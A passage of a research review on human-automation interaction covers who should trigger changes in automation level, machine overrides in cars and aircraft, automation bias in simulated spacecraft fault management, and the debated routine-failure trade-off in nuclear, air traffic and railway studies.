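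The comparison between the EEG system and the space bar is weaker because only workload differed significantly and the students came from two separate experiments. The EEG measurements may not have been what reduced workload, since switching at arbitrary times might have saved students about as much effort. In the first experiment, students with the EEG system did not differ significantly from their yoked partners in workload or on any of the three tasks, although the yoked students most inclined to trust automation had poorer situation awareness.

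Bailey and colleagues also found that students who used the automation more often were worse at tracking, and they suggest that pressing the button distracted them. But students had instructions to press it when they felt their performance slipping, so poor tracking could equally have caused the presses. The analysis also appears to count three trials from each of 18 students as 54 separate observations, which makes the relationship look more certain than it is.

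Two earlier experiments fit Rouse's argument that the people who most need help are the least able to arrange it. Harris, Hancock and Arthur (1993) found that tired people were less likely to turn on automation, even when they were supposed to. Harris and three colleagues (1994) found that leaving the choice to people might be less beneficial than leaving it to the computer when workload could change abruptly or unexpectedly. The evidence is thin, however. Bailey and colleagues note that the 1993 study found few effects, which its researchers attributed to differences in how people used the automation.

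### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study compared the operator's choice with. Hancock, Arthur and Caird compared it with fixed automation, Kidwell and colleagues with a performance trigger, and Bailey and colleagues with the same help given at the same times without the operator choosing it. Choosing for oneself could be better than fixed automation and still be worse than getting the same help without having to ask.

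The effort of giving a command matters too. Suppose that noticing the need for help and pressing a button takes 2 seconds of attention. If the computer then helps for 10 seconds, as in Bailey's experiment, asking for help uses a fifth of the time gained. If the help lasts five minutes, asking uses less than 1%. Kidwell's students could change the level at any time and did not have to renew their choice every 10 seconds. Bailey and colleagues acknowledge that 10 seconds may have been the wrong length and that people might do better if they could set the length themselves.

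The tasks also differed in pace. Tracking needs constant correction, so every glance at another part of the screen reduces accuracy. Analysing drone images leaves gaps in which an operator can consider whether to change the level of automation. Human invocation should therefore work better for supervisors than for people steering by hand, but none of these studies varied only the pace of the task.

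Performance triggers may also be a weak baseline for judging operators' decisions about when to change the level of automation. In *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013) tested whether the benefits in the Air Force laboratory's earlier experiments came from good timing or just from changing the level. The level depended on performance for one group of participants and on elapsed time for another. The groups did not perform significantly differently. With 24 participants in total, the experiment could have missed anything but a large difference, and the level changed more often in the group with the performance trigger. Still, if a timer works about as well as a performance trigger, an operator who does better than the trigger has not outperformed a very good method.

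### Suggestions and shared control

Clamann (2003), in *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, a master's thesis at North Carolina State University, compared changes in automation that the computer suggested with changes it imposed. Forty people with no experience of air traffic control directed simulated aircraft while watching a gauge. The computer suggested or imposed a change based on their performance on the gauge task, which was used to measure how busy they were. Some people received automated help with one stage of the work, such as gathering information or carrying out actions, and a control group received none.

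In Clamann's experiment, people performed better during automated periods when the computer had suggested the automation than when it had imposed it, and there was no sign that this advantage depended on the stage of work. The results did not support Clamann's expectation that suggestions would suit simple help, such as gathering information, while mandatory changes would suit help with analysis and decisions because considering a suggestion would interrupt difficult thinking.

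The experiment divided forty people among five groups, leaving about eight in each, too few to rule out a moderate difference between stages. People could also decline a suggestion, so suggested automation ran only when they wanted it. Some of its advantage may come from leaving out the moments when automation would have got in their way.

In a robot-arm experiment, Li and colleagues (2013) tested a hybrid in which either the student or the computer could start a change in the level of automation, the student by command and the computer in response to performance. The hybrid generally worked best. O'Hara and Higgins report that students could also override the computer's changes, and that they preferred the hybrid to a fixed level or either trigger alone.

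Students told Li and colleagues that they preferred their own commands to the computer's triggers. They felt more in control, and the computer's unexpected changes sometimes confused them. Yet the hybrid succeeded, so students evidently benefited from the computer's changes even though they would not have chosen to rely on those alone. The experiment does not separate the value of being able to ask for a change first from that of being able to undo what the computer did.

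### Acting without permission

An override is useful only if there is time for it, and at the end of a takeoff run there may not be. Experiments by Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999) suggest that clearer information cannot fully make up for the lack of time, since a better display did not work as well as transferring authority to the automation. A "Go" or "Abort" message saves the pilot from interpreting the alert, but the pilot still has to believe the message and act on it.

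Taking the decision away from people also means they may not understand what the machine is doing. To deal with this, Inagaki, Itoh and Moray proposed level 6.5 in 1997, at which the machine announces an action and carries it out at the same moment. At level 6 it would first give people time to veto the action, and at level 7 it would act first and explain afterwards. Inagaki, Furukawa and Itoh (2005), in *Human Interaction with Adaptive Automation*, illustrate the difference with a car on adaptive cruise control when the vehicle ahead brakes too hard for the system's ordinary braking to handle.

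| Level | What the car does |
| --- | --- |
| 4 | Sounds an alert and leaves the emergency braking to the driver |
| 6 | Sounds an alert, then brakes hard if the driver has not responded within 2 seconds |
| 6.5 | Sounds an alert and brakes hard at the same time |
| 7 | Brakes hard, then tells the driver some seconds later |

At 50 km/h a car covers about 28 metres in the 2 seconds that level 6 allows, or slightly less if its ordinary brakes are already on. Levels 6.5 and 7 avoid this delay. Inagaki and colleagues dropped level 7 from further study because it brakes no sooner than level 6.5 and may leave the driver unaware of what is happening.

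Inagaki and colleagues tested the level 4 version on 20 students in a driving simulator. Before receiving any alerts, the students took an average of 1.62 seconds to brake when the vehicle ahead slowed sharply. After several correct alerts, they took 1.29 seconds. Then the system missed an emergency, and they took 2.63 seconds, a second longer than without alerts. Half the students faced a second missed alert immediately after and braked in 1.73 seconds, so the first one had made them more watchful. But ratings of trust soon recovered once the alerts worked again, and the researchers conclude that designers cannot count on the watchfulness lasting and argue that the car needs a technical backup.

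This is a good argument against relying on an alert, but it does not show that the car should brake by itself. Automatic braking that depended on the same sensors as the alert would have missed the same emergency, so the backup would have to detect danger in some other way.

Preventing an action is harder to justify to drivers than braking for them. In the simulator experiment by Itoh and Inagaki (2014), when skilled drivers turned towards a passing vehicle, hard protection overrode them and steered the car to a safe position. O'Hara and Higgins report that this override prevented collisions best. Soft protection did only about as well as an alert, which weakens the case for a stiffer wheel as a compromise.

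Drivers found all three systems acceptable but gave the override the lowest rating. This could matter for safety if drivers are able to turn a system off. Suppose an override would prevent 90% of these collisions but 40% of drivers disable it, while an alert would prevent 60% and only 5% disable it. The override would then prevent 54% of collisions overall and the alert 57%. (These figures are invented, and a designer could also prevent drivers from turning the override off.)

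Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999), in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, studied how people's trust changes when automation can take over decisions under time pressure. They later studied the same questions in fault management in process control. Trust rose with reliability and fell when the automation made mistakes. It also fell when people disagreed with the automation, even if the automation was right. This complicates the case for machine authority, because overriding a person is most useful when the machine is right and the person is wrong.

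When the automation took safety actions and no one could intervene, trust held steady if the automation was 100% reliable but tended to decline if it was highly reliable and not perfect. Real systems are not perfectly reliable. Itoh and colleagues conclude that operators need good situation awareness to accept such automation, which is also a reason to prefer level 6.5 to level 7.

### Why people switch to manual

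If operators decide when to switch between manual and automatic control, the quality of their decisions depends on what makes them switch. John Lee and Neville Moray studied this with a simulated pasteurization plant, in which people could run parts of the process by hand or leave them to three automatic controllers. Lee's University of Illinois thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, describes four experiments in which people rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control.

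The two ratings together predicted how people divided the work. *Understanding Is Key*, a later analysis of trust in a real automation system, states that operators with more confidence in themselves than in the automation tend to do the task by hand. It adds that people in the pasteurization experiments turned to even unreliable automation when faults made the plant too hard to manage manually.

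Lee's model tracked trust and self-confidence over time and included each person's standing bias towards manual or automatic control. It explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in the use of the three controllers, and it still worked in another experiment with different faults. These figures are high for a model of human choices, but they do not measure the influence of trust alone, because some people simply preferred one mode and a model of this type can also use a person's past choices to predict the next one.

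A fault affected operators' trust in a controller over several trials, so they might avoid the controller for some time after it was working properly again. Operators checked a controller more often when they did not trust it, which presumably left them less time for the rest of the plant.

Operators can trust the automation, or feel confident in themselves, without knowing whether they or the machine would do the job better at that moment. An overconfident operator will keep a task that the machine should have, and a timid one will give up a task too early. Bailey's students may have been overconfident. They could automate tracking as often as they liked, but most had it automated only about 7% of the time, while a few used automation for up to 40% of the experiment.

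Personality also seems to affect which level of automation operators choose. In the Air Force experiment that compared operators' choices with a performance trigger, highly extraverted people chose a level at which the computer acted unless they vetoed it, while less extraverted people chose one at which it waited for their consent. If operators choose the level, the machine's authority may therefore depend partly on who is on shift. A machine trigger avoids that problem but makes its own errors in detecting when people need help.

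### The recent debate

Gloria Calhoun, who had worked on both kinds of system at the Air Force Research Laboratory, has since favored letting the operator decide. Her article *Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation* (Calhoun, 2022) puts automation that people adjust themselves at the forefront of human-automation teaming. The laboratory had already shown 19 drone operators an interface for moving between manual control and broad commands, and their ratings and comments were encouraging. This is evidence that operators would like such a system, but it doesn't show whether they would switch at the right moments.

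Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024), at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, lean instead toward letting the machine start the change. They argue in *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* that adjusting the automation gives an already overtaxed pilot another task, which an adaptive system would handle itself. They also mention pilots who are compromised in an extreme event. A pilot who has lost consciousness cannot invoke automation, so a strict rule that only the operator may start a change would leave the aircraft without help. This case supports machine invocation in rare emergencies, but it does not show that the machine should also adjust a healthy pilot's workload throughout an ordinary flight.

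Giving people more choice does not always help, even when no control is transferred. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues let people choose how much information the automation gave about itself. More information helped people use the automation more accurately, but those who could choose the amount were no more accurate than those with a fixed setting.

A quick override may make machine invocation easier to accept. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025), a meta-analysis of studies from 2000 to 2025, found that adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance and safety. It also reports healthier trust when the machine responds to events or to the person's state, makes its changes visible and lets people override them quickly. Switching based on performance can damage trust if it is poorly timed or hard to understand.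 These findings suit jobs where the operator has time to undo a change, but they offer little guidance for the last second before V1.

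## Laboratory experiments in which the automation fails

The argument over who should decide when to switch to manual control stops mattering when the automation breaks down, because the person then has to take the task back whether or not it is a good moment. Researchers study this by making the automation fail on purpose, which they can do in several ways:

- The automation stops completely, and the person has to do its job by hand.
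- It keeps running but misses something, such as two aircraft on a collision course, and the person has to notice and deal with it.
- It gives wrong advice, and the person has to reject the advice and find the right answer.

People know that an aid has failed when it goes blank, but they notice a missed event or a wrong diagnosis only if they check. Someone who copes well when the aid goes blank may therefore still be misled when it makes a mistake.

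A person taking over must also combine manual skill to stabilize the process with cognitive skill to diagnose the fault (Bainbridge, 1983). O'Hara and Higgins add that unplanned returns to manual control bring very high workload, just when the person is trying to find out what has been going on.

Experimenters choose how often the automation fails, and the rates vary widely. In *Level of Automation and Failure Frequency Effects on Simulated Lunar Lander Performance*, Marquez and Ramirez exposed some pilots to a 75% failure rate during simulated Moon landings. At that rate, an experiment measures how well people recover from failures they expect, not how they respond to unexpected ones.

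### The routine-failure trade-off

Many researchers suspected that automating more of a task improves performance while the automation works but worsens it when the automation fails. Some call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. Individual experiments were mostly small and gave mixed results, so Linda Onnasch and three colleagues combined 18 of them in a 2014 meta-analysis.

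Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions within each experiment, giving manual work a 0 and the least automated system a 1. For instance, an aid that diagnoses a fault and recommends a repair ranks above one that only diagnoses it. The method can't rank a system with more authority at an early stage against one with less authority at a later stage, but none of the 18 experiments made that comparison.

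Few of the original articles reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the results too. One condition ranked above another only if it was significantly better, and otherwise the two tied. They then calculated Kendall's tau for each experiment, which measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if the rankings match perfectly, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they are unrelated.

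Suppose an experiment compares three aids, and only the most automated one is significantly better than the others. Of the three possible pairs of aids, two are in the expected order and one is a tie, so

τ = 2 / √(3 × 2) ≈ 0.82

The last step was to average tau over the experiments that had measured each outcome.

| Outcome as automation increases | Experiments | Average τ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main task, automation working | 16 | +0.51 |
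| Main task, after return to manual | 9 | −0.34 |
| Secondary task, automation working | 8 | +0.29 |
| Secondary task, after return to manual | 3 | 0 |
| Rated workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The first two rows show the trade-off between better routine performance with more automation and worse performance once people had to take over. The other costs and benefits are less certain. The fall in workload just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the fall in situation awareness just met it. Workload fell in six experiments but rose in two, and awareness fell in five but rose in two.

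Onnasch and colleagues also found that the trade-off was much steeper in six experiments that ranged from automation that helps people understand a situation to automation that helps them choose what to do. In these experiments, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a return to manual control. They concluded that every medium degree of automation carries some risk, but that people who may have to take over should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions.

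The figure of −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a return to manual control, and both came from the same Berlin laboratory. Tau also reflects only the direction of a difference, so a barely significant difference counts as much as a very large one. The meta-analysis is therefore reasonable evidence that the trade-off exists, but very little evidence of how large it is. Jamieson and Skraaning, whose results from a nuclear simulator challenge the trade-off, also doubt that anyone can use such data to predict performance in a complex system.

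### Complacency and lost memory

In his part of the article by Hancock and colleagues, Christopher Wickens, one of Onnasch's co-authors, proposes that complacency and the loss of the "generation effect" cause the poor response to failures.

Complacency here means checking the automation too little because it usually works. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that it occurs when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. It is therefore less of a character flaw than the name suggests, since a person who has to steer and manage fuel by hand benefits from attending to those jobs but usually gains nothing by checking a gauge the computer already monitors.

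The generation effect is people's tendency to remember things better when they have produced them themselves. An operator who chose to open a valve will probably remember that it is open, and why. If the computer chose, the operator may have seen that the valve was open but not remember this when the computer fails.

The two causes call for different remedies. If people aren't looking, a designer can try to get them to look. If they look but don't retain what they see, they may need to take part in the decisions. That would also explain why it seems to matter whether automation only helps people understand a situation or also selects the action.

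Asking people to pay attention may not help much when automation fails. *The effects of automation-induced complacency on fault diagnosis and management performance* reports an experiment in which people ran a simulated industrial process under different instructions, designed to make some of them more attentive and accountable than others. When a diagnostic aid failed for the first time, people were significantly worse at diagnosing and managing the fault, and there were comparatively few differences between the groups.

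Wickens himself does not think the trade-off is inevitable. A smaller meta-analysis that he and four colleagues published in 2010 found that more automation did not necessarily worsen the response to failures. He suggests that intuitive displays and training to expect the unexpected might protect people from the trade-off.

### An exception with a veto

An experiment in a simulated spacecraft produced one of the clearest exceptions. In *Automated fault-management in a simulated spaceflight micro-world*, Lorenz, Di Nocera and colleagues (2002) had people look after a system that controlled a cabin's atmosphere. At the low level of automation, a computerized guide helped them find faults. At the medium level, the computer diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. At the high level, it also carried out the repair unless the person objected, which O'Hara and Higgins say they had 45 seconds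 to do. The aid failed completely in 10% of the trials.

While the aids worked, people identified faults faster and more accurately and reported less workload. When the aids failed, fault identification slowed more at the medium level of automation than at the high level, the opposite of what the trade-off predicts. Lorenz and colleagues' explanation is that, before the failure, people at the high level did not have to carry out repairs and so spent the time examining faults.

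O'Hara and Higgins cite a 2001 account by the same group, probably of the same experiment, but describe a different pattern, in which performance got worse at both the medium and high levels and held up better at the low level. The medium level was not a safe compromise in either account, but there is some doubt about whether the high level was better.

The veto may have mattered more than the level of automation. According to a later Berlin study of the same kind of task, people at the high level had a fixed period in which to object and could not speed up the repair by agreeing quickly. Checking the diagnosis therefore did not delay the repair, as it would in a system that acts as soon as the person approves.

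### Following wrong advice

The Berlin study used an aid of that second kind. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 56 engineering students to supervise the life-support system of a simulated space capsule. When an alarm came on, the students had to identify the fault, order a repair, and keep the affected part of the system stable for the 60 seconds the repair took. Each reading appeared only after a student clicked on it, so the researchers had a record of what every student checked.

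One group of 14 did everything by hand, and three other groups of 14 had aids. The simplest aid gave a diagnosis, another also listed the actions to take, and the most automated one carried out the actions once the student approved. The experiment had five 40-minute blocks. Everyone worked by hand in the first and last blocks, and the groups with aids used them in the middle three.

The aids helped considerably when they were working. Students with an aid diagnosed about 100% of the faults correctly, compared with 91% for those without. Students with the most automated aid took an average of 20.9 seconds to identify a fault, while the other two aided groups took more than 28 seconds. All three aids gave the same diagnoses, so students with the most automated one were apparently quicker to accept them.

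After the aids were removed, students diagnosed faults at least as well as they had at the start, but they differed in how well they kept the oxygen level in range during a repair. Those who had been doing this themselves had improved since the first block, while those whose aid had done it for them were slightly worse. Theaided students had declined only in the part of the job that the aid had taken over, perhaps because they had practised it less. Manzey and colleagues call the evidence for this weak, and they tested it by combining the two groups that had simpler aids. In the meta-analysis, the same result is a tau of −0.82, one of the two results behind the figure of −0.90.

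Near the end of the fourth block, the researchers had the aid give a wrong diagnosis after 18 correct ones. The students knew that the aid was not perfect, and the researchers had told them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. Even so, 18 of the 42 students with an aid (43%) followed the wrong advice. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

Following wrong advice in this way is called a commission error, and the tendency to let a computer's advice replace one's own analysis is called automation bias. In earlier experiments with the same task, between 21% and 75% of people made this error, so the 43% found here is not a general rate. The error was not significantly more common with more automation. Six students followed the wrong advice with the simplest aid, seven with the aid that listed actions and five with the most automated one. With only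 14 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference, and Manzey and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which wrong advice did more harm when the aid recommended an action than when it only supplied information.

Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Students who caught the error had spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who followed the advice spent no longer than they had when the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues suspected that the students who followed the advice had looked at the numbers without taking them in.

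A second experiment tested this with 88 students and the most automated aid. This time the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and asked what the student had just seen. Eleven students had followed the wrong advice:

- Six had not checked everything they needed to.
- Four had checked everything but could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three of these remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the wrong diagnosis, when the flow was much lower.
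- One knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, without being able to give a clear reason.

Many organizations require a person to review the data before approving what a computer proposes, and they may keep a log to prove that the review took place. Five of these eleven students would have passed an audit of such a log, which casts some doubt on this safeguard, although the numbers are very small.

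Half the students in the second experiment saw the aid give one wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Only 2 of these 44 followed its wrong advice at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen it fail earlier. The early failure also reduced trust, which took roughly 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Checking did not decline as trust returned. Students who had seen the early failure kept opening 97% of the necessary readings, while the others opened 92%.

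Students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses in a row were no more likely to follow the wrong one than students who had seen five. This suggests that people can become too trusting almost at once if nothing has yet gone wrong. It doesn't rule out complacency that builds up over months, and Manzey and colleagues say that a few hours in a laboratory may understate such effects.

### Returning the task for a while

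Another remedy is adaptive automation, which gives the task back to the person from time to time. In the Navy experiment on engine monitoring, the share of the automation's misses that participants detected rose from about 35% to about 62% after ten minutes of manual work.

*Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) reports an experiment of the same design. Detection also improved significantly, by about 66% according to O'Hara and Higgins. The two publications may well describe the same data, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmations. In 2020, O'Hara and Higgins knew of no other study that had specifically tested whether adaptive automation helps people manage failures.

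It isn't clear why ten minutes of manual work should help. It might refresh people's knowledge of how the gauges behave, or break a habit of ignoring them. According to *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, researchers knew when complacency occurs and how to prevent it, but had no strong psychological explanation. The paper describes an attempt to supply one with a computer model that reproduces human performance under automation.

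The Berlin results raise the possibility that people could get a similar benefit from seeing the automation fail, without taking the task back. But Parasuraman and colleagues' participants had already met many failures before their manual period and were still missing most of them, so seeing failures cannot fully explain the benefit of manual control. A direct comparison would be useful, because the two remedies have different drawbacks. A staged failure takes only a minute or two, but an organization could safely arrange one only in a simulator. Manual periods use up some of the time the automation was supposed to save. *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency* concerns five-minute manual periods separated by about 20 minutes of automation. On that schedule, people would do the job themselves a fifth of the time.

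### Predicting a poor response

A fixed schedule returns the task to the person whether or not they need it. An adaptive system could do better if it could predict when someone was likely to respond badly to a failure. Performance triggers are of little use here, because a supervisor's performance may give no sign of a problem until the automation fails.

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2024), in *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails*, examined whether people's self-ratings could predict how well they would perform after the automation failed. Participants managed simulated air traffic with automation that resolved most conflicts between aircraft but missed some. At intervals, they rated their workload, fatigue and trust in the automation.

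When people's trust rose above their own average, they were slower to deal with the next conflict that the automation missed, but only if their trust was generally average or high. A rise in fatigue made people faster, but only if they were less tired than most. Workload made no difference. The result for trust fits with complacency and suggests that a system could reduce the automation when trust rises.

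In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) repeated their test on a larger scale, with 204 students divided into two equal groups. For one group, the automation resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. For the other, it only highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the students had to judge which pairs would come too close and then act. In each group, the automation failed on 6 of 30 conflicts over an hour and a half. The simulation paused every three minutes for the ratings.

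Students with the more automated system took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts that it missed. This supports the trade-off, in a much larger sample than most earlier experiments had. But the two groups resolved a similar share of the missed conflicts, and students with the less automated system intervened more often when no conflict existed, so they may have been faster partly because they were more ready to act. They had also been resolving conflicts by hand throughout, while the other group had rarely done so since training.

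The warning signs from the earlier study did not hold up. With the same automation, at the same university and with the same number of students, neither trust nor fatigue predicted how fast people responded. When the researchers combined the two new groups, none of the ratings predicted speed. Some did predict whether students resolved a missed conflict at all:

| One-point rise above the person's own average | Effect on the odds of resolving the conflict |
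| --- | --- |
| Workload | Divided by 1.75 |
| Fatigue | Divided by 1.40 |
| Trust | Multiplied by 1.36 |

For example, students who normally resolve 80% of missed conflicts have odds of 4 to 1. If their workload rises by one point on the ten-point scale, the odds fall to about 2.3 to 1, a resolution rate of 70%. A one-point rise in fatigue would lower the rate to about 74%, and a one-point rise in trust would raise it to about 84%.

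Higher trust was associated with slower responses in the 2024 article, but with fewer missed conflicts in the 2025 article. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that the students whose trust rose had learned to predict what the automation would do. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. They also point out that students in the second study were more tired and reported more workload, perhaps because they had first spent an hour judging 560 pairs of aircraft.

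The ratings are also hard to separate. Students who reported more workload tended to report more fatigue, and the researchers analysed each rating in its own model, so the two results may partly reflect the same effect. Trust can also change with fatigue. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, people's trust in an imperfect aid for finding undersea threats declined over the sessions as they tired.

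### Adapting before the failure

Even if the workload result is right and a system could measure workload without stopping the job every three minutes, it would still need a rule for responding to a high reading. Most adaptive systems respond by adding automation. That may reduce the workload, but it also moves the person towards the condition in which students took 12 seconds longer to step in. Reducing the automation keeps people in practice but gives more work to someone who already has too much.

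Trust is an even worse trigger, because the two studies imply opposite responses to it. A designer who followed the earlier study would reduce the automation when trust rose, and might disturb people just as they were getting good at predicting its mistakes.

The possible gain is also modest if failures are rare. Suppose supervisors are one point above their usual workload 20% of the time, failures are equally likely at any time, and a perfect adaptation would restore their success rate from 70% to 80%. Supervisors would then succeed on 2 more of every 100 conflicts that the automation misses, but the system would have to adapt for a fifth of every shift. Only the two success rates have any connection to the data. The gain would be larger if automation tends to fail when people are busiest, which is likely in jobs where heavy traffic or bad weather strains both.

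Griffiths and colleagues mention changes that leave the automation as it is, such as rescheduling tasks or presenting information differently. Postponing a routine job for a tired controller lowers the workload without making the controller less involved in handling the aircraft, and it does little harm if the prediction is wrong.

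## Trials with professionals and in realistic settings

Most people in the failure experiments were students who had just learned the task. Jamieson and Skraaning counted only four experiments that used anyone else among the 18 in the meta-analysis of the routine-failure trade-off. Professionals know their equipment better, and many work in crews that follow written procedures, so they may catch failures that students miss. But they have spent years with automation that works, which could make them slower to suspect it.

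### Eight crews and a stuck valve

The best-known challenge to the trade-off is Jamieson and Skraaning's (2020) *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, which analysed an experiment that the Halden Reactor Project ran in Norway in 2002. Eight licensed crews of three worked through written procedures in a full-scope nuclear control room simulator, which reproduces the behaviour of a whole plant. They worked under four conditions, one manual and three with increasing automation of the procedures.

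Each session began with a routine test of the reactor's pressure relief system, which took about half an hour and involved opening and closing 16 pilot valves. One of them failed and left a relief valve stuck open, so the automated procedure could not continue. The crew was supposed to shut a block valve instead. A disturbance elsewhere in the plant, such as a leak in the turbine hall, then triggered the relief system again, as did a later automatic shutdown of the reactor. Each time, the crew had to close the block valve quickly to avoid losing coolant.

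| Measure | Expected effect of more automation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Response time after the failure | Slower | No significant difference |
| Task performance after the failure | Worse | No significant difference |
| Workload | Lower | No significant difference |
| Situation awareness | Worse | Better |
| Operators' own ratings of being out of the loop | Worse | Worse |

Situation awareness rose steadily across the four conditions, a fairly large effect that accounted for 30% of the variation in scores. Jamieson and Skraaning explain the missing trade-off by arguing that the evidence for it comes mostly from simple tasks, and that effects found there may not carry over to expert crews doing complex work. They advise designers to be cautious about applying the trade-off to such work.

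The experiment was one of four they had reanalysed for a 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. Another tested automated procedures on a simulator of the Électricité de France prototype in which operators choose the level of automation. Routine work was more efficient with more automation, and the researchers found no effect on performance after failures, situation awareness or workload. Jamieson and Skraaning list this among their studies of licensed operators, but mention that most participants were engineers, who worked alone and did not have to use the automated procedures.

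In a 2009 experiment at Halden, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and the operators helped it when something failed. The researchers looked for moments when operators had lost track of events, using performance scores, video, interviews and a button that an expert observer pressed. They picked out 17 suspicious cases from 144 for experts to examine. Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that the expected lapses were absent. The search had no condition with less automation for comparison, so it can show that severe lapses were rare but not that automation had no effect on them.

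The remaining study, from 1998, raises doubts about whether automation can be measured in realistic work at all. Experts had classified six scenarios by their level of automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the classification from records of what the plant's automatic devices did. They counted the devices' actions, added up how long the devices were active, and subtracted the operators' manual work in various ways. Different formulas could produce almost any classification. This is a serious problem for measuring a whole plant's automation with a number, but a less serious one for the procedure experiments, in which the researchers set how much of one procedure the computer would do.

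### Did the automation fail?

Several of the researchers behind the trade-off disputed the result. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA is the degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) object that a valve failed while the procedure system kept working. The trade-off concerns what happens when the aid itself disappears or gives wrong advice. An aid that works properly while the plant breaks down would be expected to help, and a higher degree of automation might help more.

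Jamieson and Skraaning reply that automation depends on sensors, valves and power supplies. When one of these fails, automation that works as designed can still leave the crew without support, as happened when the procedure could not continue. Some defenders of the trade-off accept that the stuck valve was a realistic failure. Such experiments are scarce. Kanaan and Donmez reviewed 164 studies of automated driving and found only two in which the failure came from the larger system around the automation.

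The stuck valve was a fair test of one kind of failure, in which an automated procedure cannot get past a step. Such a stop may alert the crew to the problem, much as students notice when an aid goes blank. In the Berlin experiments, by contrast, people had to notice that a confidently stated diagnosis was false. The nuclear result is therefore weak evidence of how a licensed crew would respond if a procedure system instructed them to take the wrong step.

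The measure of situation awareness is a weaker part of the study. At the end of each scenario, operators rated how important eight plant measurements had been, and the researchers compared these with experts' ratings. As Wickens and colleagues point out, an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. By the end of a scenario, the crew may also have worked out a problem that had confused them earlier. Jamieson and Skraaning say that the questionnaire avoids interrupting realistic work and that it detected differences between scenarios in another experiment. It probably measures some kind of understanding, but it cannot show that crews with more automation knew what was happening when the valve stuck.

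The operators' ratings are consistent with the trade-off. They reported more difficulty staying in the loop and worse cooperation with the automation as it did more of the work. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because performance did not change, and suggested that the operators may have been unused to the system or disliked it. Wickens and colleagues think the ratings deserve more attention because they concern exactly the problem under dispute. Crews that find a job harder may maintain their performance through extra effort until another problem arises.

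Eight crews are also a very small sample for showing that an effect is absent. A comparison of two conditions with eight crews has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.2 times its standard deviation across crews, which is a large effect. Jamieson and Skraaning later added data from two more scenarios, which by their calculation raised the statistical power to 94%, and still found no significant effect on response time or performance. This makes a large effect unlikely in these scenarios, though the power figure depends on the assumed effect size.

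Every crew met a stuck valve in all four conditions, so after the first session they had reason to expect trouble with a valve. More data of the same kind would not restore the surprise. With eight crews and four conditions in random order, only about two crews would have met their first stuck valve in any given condition. Some crews never found the block-valve solution and others were slow to apply it again, so they had not simply learned the answer.

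Finally, the experiment measured performance during failures but not routine performance, so it could not have shown a trade-off between the two. Wickens and colleagues conclude that the question remains open for complex work. That seems right, and it means control room designers have no reliable figure for how much worse their crews would respond to failures of a more automated system.

### Better displays

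A display might protect crews by showing them what the automation is doing, which researchers call automation transparency. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that transparency helped when the automation controlled individual components. The benefits did not appear in their third experiment, where the automation carried out the steps of procedures.

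This matters for the dispute because the nuclear crews also worked with automated procedures. The transparency experiments give no strong reason to attribute the crews' good performance to a display that kept them informed. A designer also cannot assume that a more informative screen will make up for giving the machine more authority.

### Air traffic and railways

Jamieson and Skraaning's list of realistic studies includes a 2005 experiment in which Metzger and Parasuraman gave 20 experienced air traffic controllers an aid for detecting conflicts between aircraft. The controllers did better with the aid when it worked. When it was unreliable, they tended to do worse than by hand, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.14), so it counts as zero in the meta-analysis. The unreliable condition always came last, so practice could have hidden part of the loss.

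A null result like this is poor evidence that professionals are unaffected. A small-sample result that leans towards harm is a reason to test more controllers when a missed conflict can cause a collision.

The trials by Hilburn and colleagues with military controllers and by Di Flumeri and colleagues with controllers in the Munich simulation favoured adaptive over constant automation, but neither tested how well controllers recover from a failure.

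In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe and colleagues found that workload in railway signalling fell as automation increased, both in normal running and during disruption. Performance varied least from person to person at the highest level of automation. They see this as a strong case for automation, but add that a middle level may give much of the benefit at a lower cost. Disruption makes signalling harder but does not necessarily make the automation fail, so the study provides more evidence about automation's routine benefits than about the harm when it fails.

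### A third crew member in the helicopter

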